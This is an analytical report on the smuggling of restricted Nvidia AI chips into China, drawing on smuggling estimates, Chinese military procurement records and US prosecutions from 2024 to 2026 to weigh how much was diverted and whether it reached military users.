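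The estimate uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, because the Wall Street Journal counted about 70 and the true number could have been half or double that. Monthly sales range from 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor. The geometric mean of each range, which is the square root of the product of its low and high values, is about 75 vendors and 130 chips. Over 12 months, that gives 75 × 130 × 12, or 117,000 chips a year, which is close to the published median.

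In the second route, cloud companies in Southeast Asia act as fronts, order chips openly and divert some of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. The same method gives about 63,000 diverted chips. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The cloud route therefore raises the median only modestly.

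The table shows how much varying each assumption changes the total for its route when the others are held at their midpoints.

| Assumption | Range | Chips per year at the low end | Chips per year at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vendors | 38 to 150 | 59,000 | 234,000 |
| Monthly sales per vendor | 17 to 1,000 | 15,000 | 900,000 |
| Number of cloud fronts | 1 to 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
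| Yearly order per cloud front | 10,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Share diverted by cloud fronts | 40% to 99% | 40,000 | 99,000 |

The estimate depends far more on monthly sales per vendor than on any other input. The low end of that range matches the average Grunewald and Fist took from press reports, about 200 chips per vendor per year. At that average, the 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips through the first route. To reach 117,000, they would have to average nearly eight times as many.

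They had reasons for a higher estimate. Reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and may have missed the most professional smugglers. But they acknowledged that the press is more likely to notice large orders, which would make the typical vendor look bigger than it is. The formula also counts a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another, which must happen sometimes in a resale market. They also expected their figures to understate how difficult smuggling is, because they had modeled how it could succeed but not how it could fail.

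Based on this evidence, smugglers probably moved tens of thousands of chips in 2024. The claim that the total passed 100,000 is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist wrote in one passage that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least that many, but elsewhere they called it "more likely than not." Their model supports only the weaker wording.

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up only about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, and 6% (range 1% to 30%) of the capacity for running finished models. Most of the rest came from Huawei's chips and from about a million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US government restricted it in April 2025. Once the supply of H20s stopped, smuggled chips could make up a larger share even if smuggling did not grow.

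### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened controls that spring. The newspaper drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, so its figure was a partial count of actual trade, whereas Grunewald and Fist's earlier estimate came from a model.

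The two can still be compared roughly. The reported orders for $103 million and $120 million both come to about $50,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips. The 2024 median of 140,000 chips is 35,000 every three months, so the newspaper's minimum is a little over half the 2024 rate. Many of the chips in the 2025 trade were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which cost more, so $1 billion probably bought fewer than 20,000, though each Blackwell chip was also more powerful. The report makes the lower part of the CNAS range look too low for 2025 and is compatible with most of the rest.

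Shipping records support a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 300 chips at $50,000 each. This total is best treated as a minimum, because it covers only shipments that investigators could identify individually. Smugglers told reporters that they labeled some cargo as tea or toys, and such shipments would not show up in a search for processors.

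Nvidia disputed the broader account of smuggling throughout this period. In 2023, it told Reuters that it did not allow exports of the A100 or H100 to China and would act if it learned that a customer had broken the rules. In 2024, a spokesman told the New York Times that Nvidia "cannot track products after they are sold." In May 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that the newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

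The last two statements fit together awkwardly, because a company that cannot track its products after sale would often have no evidence of diversion even if diversion were common. The point about weight is fair for the largest systems, but smugglers were mostly selling eight-chip servers and single cards. When the Financial Times published its findings, Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled products was a losing proposition because the company serviced only authorized products. The reply left open whether buyers had the chips.

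Some of the evidence against Nvidia was weaker than it looked. Grunewald and Fist noted that Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and inferred that a reasonable share of the chips had gone to China. But according to Nvidia's annual report, many customers use Singapore only for invoicing, and shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue. Singapore did charge three people with fraud in early 2025, accusing them of misrepresenting where servers worth $390 million would end up. Swanson and Fu found no evidence that the banned chips they saw in Chinese markets had come directly from Nvidia.

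### What BIS could find out

No one was well placed to settle the argument. Sellers knew their immediate customers, but servers could pass through several distributors before reaching a user. Companies had little legal reason to look further. Only willful violations are crimes, and Grunewald and Fist report that BIS was reluctant to impose civil fines in other cases. In December 2024, the Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies that failed to investigate warning signs.

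Independent researchers had traced American parts to Russia's army by examining weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured. Nobody was collecting hardware from Chinese data centers in the same way, and anyone who tried to gather information in China risked punishment by its security services. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limited BIS's investigations there.

BIS also had few staff and little money for the job. It oversaw all dual-use exports with fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million, according to Gregory Allen's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, published by CSIS. About $55 million went to enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases that year were more than double that.

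Matt Borman, a former senior official, joked that BIS spent 100% of its time on Russia, another 100% on China and 100% on everything else. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In May 2024, it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in the United States.

The staff shortage limited the evidence of smuggling as well as the number of arrests. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days, but uncovering one can take years, so an agency with one officer in a region will find few cases even if there are many. The low number of BIS cases before 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how much smuggling took place. The shortage also makes it impossible to rule out the higher estimates, which may be one reason they became so influential. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191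 million to $313 million for 2026, a 64% increase.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called access to advanced computing a matter of both national security and geostrategic competition. Its section on enforcement made two main recommendations. First, the Commerce Department and White House offices should work with industry to explore using location verification features to check that AI chips were not in countries of concern. Second, Commerce and the intelligence agencies should start a new effort to monitor diversion worldwide, with more end-use checks in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS had no officer.

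Both ideas closely resembled proposals that Grunewald and Fist had made the month before. They had suggested verifying a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to trusted servers, since a signal can travel only so far in a given time. They had also proposed a joint team of BIS staff and intelligence analysts. The Action Plan did not adopt their proposal that companies report each large transfer of chips to BIS, and it did not revive the national caps.

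The plan set no deadlines for these measures and provided no money. The administration also did not want to cut China off from every American AI chip. Earlier in July, Nvidia had announced that the government would again license H20 sales.

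## What Chinese military bodies have bought and used

Most public evidence of Chinese military interest in American AI chips comes from purchasing notices. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their smaller orders online to attract bidders, as do universities that do military research. The notices name chips, prices and sometimes purposes, so they are good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of use. A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier promised one, but the chip may never have arrived, or it may have gone to a management school. No published review traces a restricted AI chip to a weapon in service.

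### Orders from before the chip controls

In 2022, before the first chip rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. CSET's *Silicon Twist* identifies 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. CSET counted reprogrammable chips and chips built for a single task as AI chips, along with graphics processors like Nvidia's. It found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or other Chinese companies.

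These sales were probably legal. CSET judged that none of the 97 chips was likely to have needed a license from any government, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US restricted list. It expected new suppliers to keep appearing if existing ones were targeted, and proposed controls based on the technical features of chips instead. BIS chose that approach in October 2022.

The search covered only one year of public contracts. It also missed chips inside the finished AI systems that the PLA often buys from private companies and universities.

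### Small batches after 2022

In early 2024, Reuters reviewed tender documents and found that dozens of Chinese organizations, including military bodies, had bought and received small batches of Nvidia chips since the restrictions began. The Harbin Institute of Technology, on the Entity List since 2020, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. Another restricted university bought one A100. The suppliers were largely unknown companies, and Reuters could not tell where they had found the chips. Nvidia repeated that it would act on any unlawful resale.

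Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024) then searched hundreds of tenders for Reuters to find orders that suppliers had filled after the stricter rule of November 2023. They found ten buyers of Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. No purchase exceeded several dozen chips. The buyers included a state aviation research center and a space science center, but also a provincial earthquake agency, and the tenders did not list the servers' intended uses. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and were a "negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. Baptista and colleagues could not rule out that the sellers were using old stock.

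C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for the 2024 New York Times investigation and found buyers that were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization.

The logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, also advertised for chips. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes two of its notices, both issued before any contract. In July 2024, the department announced that it intended to buy servers with four H100s for training large models. In January 2025, it sought a server with eight H100s and specified "genuine licensed products." That phrase probably meant no counterfeits, since BIS was very unlikely to license such a sale.

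### DeepSeek and the PLA

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The official also accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. PLA procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* also reports an allegation that DeepSeek acquired H100s after the US ban. Nvidia had earlier called DeepSeek's computing power compliant.

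DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a PLA unit can run one without the company's help or knowledge. A large number of mentions therefore does not prove that DeepSeek cooperated. The official said the support went beyond open access, but the source for that part of the accusation is the official's own statement, made anonymously.

There is better evidence that the PLA wanted the models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several requests that CSET collected. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training system that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. A third request was about controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

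DeepSeek trained its best-known models on lawfully bought H800s, so the PLA can benefit from American computing power by downloading a model, even if nobody has smuggled a chip.

### The Cadence settlement

The Cadence case is firmer evidence that an American company supplied a Chinese military buyer, but it did not concern AI chips. On July 28, 2025, BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge, and the settlement totaled $140 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025). The customer was the National University of Defense Technology, the military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers.

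In the Cadence case, the goods reached the buyer and the seller admitted it, neither of which a tender can show. According to the published facts, several Chinese organizations and Cadence's own employees in China tried to evade the controls. Michael Huneke, an export lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government, considers it the first major corporate case to rest on awareness of a "high probability" that goods were going to a prohibited buyer, rather than on actual knowledge. Chip distributors who ignore warning signs could face the same argument.

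### Thousands of military requests

Researchers published much larger searches in 2026. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted tools to detect ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, produce deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Some asked for Nvidia or AMD chips.

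Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were trials. They could not tell whether any had produced a system that the PLA adopted. Readers would struggle to check the report's quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the report does not cite individual documents.

McFaul and Bresnick wrote in April 2026 that the PLA had issued hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, possibly how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. A July request specified H20s for a simulated "demonstration and verification system." Many other documents required Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick said they could not assess how widely the PLA used American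 chips.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 records and maps a network of 374 companies and institutions. The Wire China reported that PLA units and academies sought particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of the requests were for A100s and A800s. One signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract to build a facility. Some suppliers offered American chips inside servers they labeled as domestic.

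The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver chips, but not the deliveries. Costello therefore went further than the records allow in telling reporters that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. Some orders clearly failed, since the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's cyber force, had to advertise some requests again in another form after the controls took effect. Costello estimated that the military needed about a year to adapt, partly by buying through shell companies and renting chips from commercial data centers.

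In July 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's public list of Chinese partners with procurement records. It found that at least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List for their military ties, subsidiaries of large defense contractors, or in one case a PLA unit. The records did not show that every deal involved Nvidia products, and one partner said none of its military contracts did. Nvidia replied that companies could freely join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us."

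### Blacklisted universities in 2025 and 2026

There is more evidence of actual purchases by universities than by PLA units, but the universities' links to the military vary. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Most of the orders it describes had stated civilian purposes, such as a hospital AI platform and a remote control system for a container terminal. The terminal order was still an open tender, so some of the 56 chips may not have been bought yet. But C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

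Four universities, two of them known for military research, bought Super Micro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which summarizes another Reuters review. In June 2026, Bloomberg News found at least seven universities with defense ties seeking access to H200s, the most powerful chips the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

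*Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), published on November 11, reported on a review of 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, had been on the Entity List since 2001. According to the records, it bought two H200s for its management school in October, paying 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000.

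In January, the university's cybersecurity school awarded two contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan for seven months, roughly what the management school paid for one H200. At that price, a university with a small budget may have little reason to buy chips. Another university institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Such work is common in aircraft and missile design, but civilian engineers do it too.

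Beihang University, which does research for military aviation and space programs, bought four A800s in April. Baptista received no comment from the universities, Nvidia or BIS.

Eight days later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two with known military ties had done so in the previous few months. Some of these may be purchases Reuters had already found, so the two counts can't be added together.

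### Which chips were smuggled?

The records usually list only the last seller in China, so they rarely show how a chip entered the country. The model and the date offer some clues. An A100, A800 or H800 may have entered China lawfully before the controls covered it. Costello's count begins in 2019, so some of the 540 requests came before any chip controls. A seller can still break US law by reselling chips imported before the controls to a university on the Entity List, but the original import was not smuggling.

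H100 purchases are more suspicious, because the controls came too soon after the chip's launch for much lawful stock to build up. Burgiss reports that a state research institute in Guangdong awarded a contract for ten H100s in April 2024, when BIS still presumptively denied export licenses for them. If the supplier delivered the chips, they had probably been diverted.

It is harder to tell whether Northwestern Polytechnical's H200s were smuggled. BIS began considering licenses for such chips in January 2026, and an official told Congress in July that a few sales had gone through. A licensed importer could have passed two on to the university, or a smuggler could have brought them in. BIS normally denies licenses for sales to the university, so someone in the supply chain probably broke US law, but no public document identifies who.

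Some military-linked purchases of Nvidia products are still lawful. According to The Wire China, Chinese companies can sell certain weaker, foreign-made products to listed universities if the products contain few enough controlled parts.

The Chinese government has objected to the American restrictions without discussing particular purchases. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, told The Wire China that the United States was using national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly. The embassy responded to Costello's findings by saying that China favored cooperation and opposed using technology and trade as weapons.

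### How much computing power do military tasks need?

In Nvidia's main reply to the tender studies, its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. That comparison is reasonable for training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), but most of the tasks in the tenders are much smaller.

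| Buyer and year | Chips | Stated task | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology, 2023 | 6 A100s | Training a deep-learning model | Purchase and receipt |
| PLA cybersecurity unit in Beijing, 2024 | 4 servers with A100s | Running password-cracking software | Request |
| PLA laboratory, 2025 | 16 H100s | Electromagnetic and infrared modeling | Request |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school, 2026 | 8 H200s in each of two contracts | Adapting AI models | Rental contracts |
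| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute, 2026 | At least 24 A100s | Simulating structures and fluid flow | Rental contract |

The laboratory that ordered the sixteen H100s named the language models it wanted to use. The larger had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold it. Retraining every parameter by the usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The order was therefore about the right size for adapting an existing model to a specialized task, but sixteen chips would need 17 years to do the computing that 100,000 could do in a day.

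Password cracking needs even less coordination, because each chip can test its own guesses without waiting for the others. Simulations vary more in how much coordination they need. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, which a cluster with 10,000 processor cores could supply in about six weeks. The unit also required the supplier to be able to provide A100s or the older V100s, but McFaul and Bresnick do not say how many.

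The total for the whole PLA is unknown. If each of the 540 requests in Costello's data had been for one eight-chip server, they would add up to 4,320 chips over six years. Nvidia's description of the PLA's supply as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" looks low by comparison, but some of the requests failed or were repeats.

Nvidia also argues that the PLA does not need its chips. Chief executive Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and the company told reporters that China has "millions to spare" of its own. The PLA does buy Chinese hardware. The Jamestown Foundation, a US policy group, found that the PLA had awarded contracts to companies that used Huawei's AI chips as a selling point, whereas in 2020 CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. But the PLA kept asking for Nvidia chips by name through 2025, so at least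 some units still preferred them or had software that depended on them.

The PLA also does not have to train a frontier model to use one. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. PLA units have asked contractors to build systems around these models. The large training clusters are therefore civilian, and the PLA may need only a few servers to run a finished model. It is unclear how much this improves PLA operations, because Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of the requested systems performed.

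## Smuggling networks and prosecutions, August 2025 to October 2026

Chinese purchasing records usually name only the last seller, so they rarely show how a chip left the United States. American court papers cover that earlier stage. In six cases announced between August 2025 and October 2026, the Justice Department charged 16 people with illegally exporting AI chips to China or conspiring to do so. Two of them, Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York, have pleaded guilty. Most of the prosecutors' claims about the others are still unproven.

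### How the networks worked

An American server company needs a license to sell restricted chips to a buyer in China, so the buyer needs an intermediary that the seller will accept as a customer. In the Los Angeles case of August 2025, prosecutors say the intermediary was ALX Solutions, a small company that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran from El Monte, California. It opened shortly after the first chip rule took effect in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. In a Florida case that November, the alleged front was Janford Realtor, which never handled real estate, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The intermediary in the server case of March 2026 was much larger, a Southeast Asian company that ordered billions of dollars' worth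 of equipment.

Intermediaries had to deceive both sellers and customs officers. Sellers want to know who will use the chips, so intermediaries named a plausible user outside China, sometimes on a signed certificate. Prosecutors say several networks also falsified the cargo descriptions and destinations they gave to customs. Only willful violations of the export rules are crimes, and the false papers later became evidence that violations were willful. For example, a trader who certified a Thai user while discussing Chinese prices in a group chat would struggle to claim a misunderstanding.

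Most of the alleged routes ran through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan. Local companies in Malaysia and Singapore could usually buy H100s without a license, so a shipment there looked lawful until it was re-exported.

Payments were often the clearest sign that something was wrong. ALX recorded more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but prosecutors say it received no money from them. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid it instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. The chips included H100s, Freifeld reported for Reuters. In the Earthmade case of October 2026, a California reseller allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Shipping companies don't normally pay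 for the cargo they carry.

### Operation Gatekeeper, from order to court

Federal agents in Texas investigated Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, under the name Operation Gatekeeper. The Wire China used the court papers to reconstruct what happened at each stage.

In October 2024, Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order covered as many as 480 chips at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, which would have made it a domestic sale that needed no export license. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips in North Carolina that November, and they went by air from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

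The next order was five times as large. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. This time, he said the user was an AI company in Thailand. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three shipments, and in February BIS agents in Atlanta detained the first shipment, which contained 32 baseboards.

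Hsu then turned to a group of warehouses around New York. Investigators say Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran a small IT business, had workers there cover Nvidia's name with that of an invented brand. Investigators found five relabeled shipments. The export papers described the goods as adapters bound for Canada, and investigators believe the chips probably continued to China.

In early May 2025, someone told federal agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent, and officials then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. On May 20, a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the chips first.

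According to prosecutors, Benlin Yuan organized the inspection. He was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese data-center company. The inspectors came on May 27, while agents watched on surveillance cameras, and an associate paid the ransom into a government-controlled account. BIS detained the chips when three trucks arrived to collect them the next day.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, but the court kept the case sealed until December. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 18, 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston.

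The $160 million figure in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers both completed and attempted exports, about 7,000 chips in all, so what reached China was worth less than that. More than $50 million came from China to fund the purchases, and the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Lenovo said Hsu had lied to it about his identity, paperwork and compliance, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 smuggling estimate, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. The buyer had a little-known shell company and had agreed to spend about $160 million on restricted chips.

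### The larger orders

The server case involves far more money and a much more senior defendant. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department calls Sun a "fixer" in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

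Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang told executives at the Southeast Asian company what to order and helped prepare false records naming that company as the user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Southeast Asia. There, a logistics firm put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

According to the Justice Department, the Southeast Asian company bought at least $2.5 billion of technology from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors had charged the three with helping to smuggle that entire amount, but prosecutors put a value on diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million in servers went to China. If that is correct, this network moved in under a month about half of what the Financial Times counted for all sellers over three months that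 year.

The allegations also show how counting machines and reading their labels can fail as an end-use check, even when inspectors do their job properly. Super Micro's compliance staff audited the Southeast Asian company in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the auditors, then set up some of them again for a Commerce Department visit.

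Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun admitted three counts of conspiracy and one of obstruction of justice, and the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Patel adds that Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro. The company is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. Chang remains a fugitive.

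On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. They allege that Shao placed orders on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that is under a separate criminal investigation, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

In the Georgia case, also from March 2026, the sellers' checks worked. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company. He certified that the servers were not going to China, and paid over $20 million in January 2024. When he asked the seller to include his associates Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly in emails about a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The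 chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai user, and the sale collapsed. An order for 500 more servers through another Thai company also failed.

When Kelly drafted a note to potential partners, Zheng allegedly told him not to mention China because it would attract the government's attention, according to messages in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The complaint says Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal.

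The EarthMade case began with Greg Lui's arrest on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of using his company, EarthMade Computer, to send more than $300 million in restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar mentions one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each.

| Case and date made public | Chips | Alleged value | Route | Stated user or recipient | Latest known outcome |
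|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | H100s and others | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Freight companies | Two arrests; arraignment set for September 2025 |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100s and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia, Thailand | False destinations | Four arrests |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | About 7,000 H100s and H200s, including attempts | $160 million | Singapore, Hong Kong; later Canada | US customer, then Thai AI company | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
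| Server case, March 2026 | H200s and B200s | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Southeast Asian company | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw's trial due March 2027; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Georgia, March 2026 | 600 servers with restricted chips in the first order | $170 million for the first order | Thailand (planned) | Two Thai companies | Three people charged; neither sale went through |
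| Earthmade, October 2026 | Servers with restricted chips | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Permitted users named in false documents | One arrest |

### Security language

The Los Angeles announcement of August 2025 said little about security. It called the chips sensitive and said they could help develop self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. In the Florida indictment three months later, prosecutors wrote that China sought AI to modernize its military, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and conduct surveillance. BIS had given almost the same reasons for the 2022 rule. These reasons describe China's aims, not the plans of whoever bought the chips in the Florida case.

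Officials went further when speaking to the press. In December 2025, Ganjei said the chips were "integral to modern military applications" and that the country that controlled them would control AI and therefore the future. The first claim is about weapons and the second is about the overall technological lead. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's National Security Division, tended to emphasize the lead. In the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he promised to protect the American advantage in chips from "our economic and military adversaries." If the aim is to protect that advantage, a sale to a Chinese advertising company is also harmful, so prosecutors have less reason to look for a military end user.

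The agencies involved also reflected the security framing. Lawyers from the National Security Division's counterintelligence and export control section worked on the Los Angeles, Florida, Houston, Georgia and server cases. The Pentagon's criminal investigators joined BIS on the Florida and Georgia cases. A senior Pentagon agent said in the Georgia announcement that illegal exports of such chips put "our warfighters at risk," although no chips had left the country in that case.

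Some of this language was hard to reconcile with the administration's own sales policy. In the Gatekeeper affidavits, BIS investigators described the H100 and H200 as among the most sensitive and controlled technologies under US export law, according to CyberScoop. On the day prosecutors made the case public, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026, the Justice Department wrote in the server case that the rules reflected a formal determination that transferring such hardware to China "poses an unacceptable risk." By then, BIS had been considering licenses for H200s for two months.

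The change in policy does not clear the defendants, who allegedly shipped chips without a license. But it makes it harder to argue that every H200 in China is dangerous in itself. A better argument for prosecuting the defendants is that licensing lets officials examine the buyer and set conditions, which they cannot do when chips are smuggled.

### Was the buyer military?

In five of the six cases, prosecutors identified no military end user when they announced the charges. The sixth, Earthmade, may be an exception. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government," which could mean the armed forces or a civilian agency.

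Prosecutors alleged a link to the Chinese military nine months after the first charges in the server case. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), US Attorney Jamie McDonald said the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military." Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that Shao also owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

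By December 2026, prosecutors had publicly alleged military-linked customers in one of the six cases, and no court had yet tested the allegations. Such links can range from a weapons contract to a shared research project, and a company that supplies missile parts may also have civilian customers for its servers.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips were going to a military buyer. To prove a willful violation of the chip rules, they have to show that the export needed a license, that nobody had one, and that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The license requirement for these chips covers every buyer in China, so a trader who knowingly ships H100s to a hospital without a license commits the same crime as one who ships them to a missile institute.

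This makes cases easier to bring, because prosecutors can use invoices, messages and bank records gathered in the United States and do not have to prove what happened inside a Chinese data center. But it also means a conviction is not evidence that the chips had a military use. A jury in the Houston case could find Gong and Yuan guilty without hearing why the Shenzhen buyer wanted the chips.

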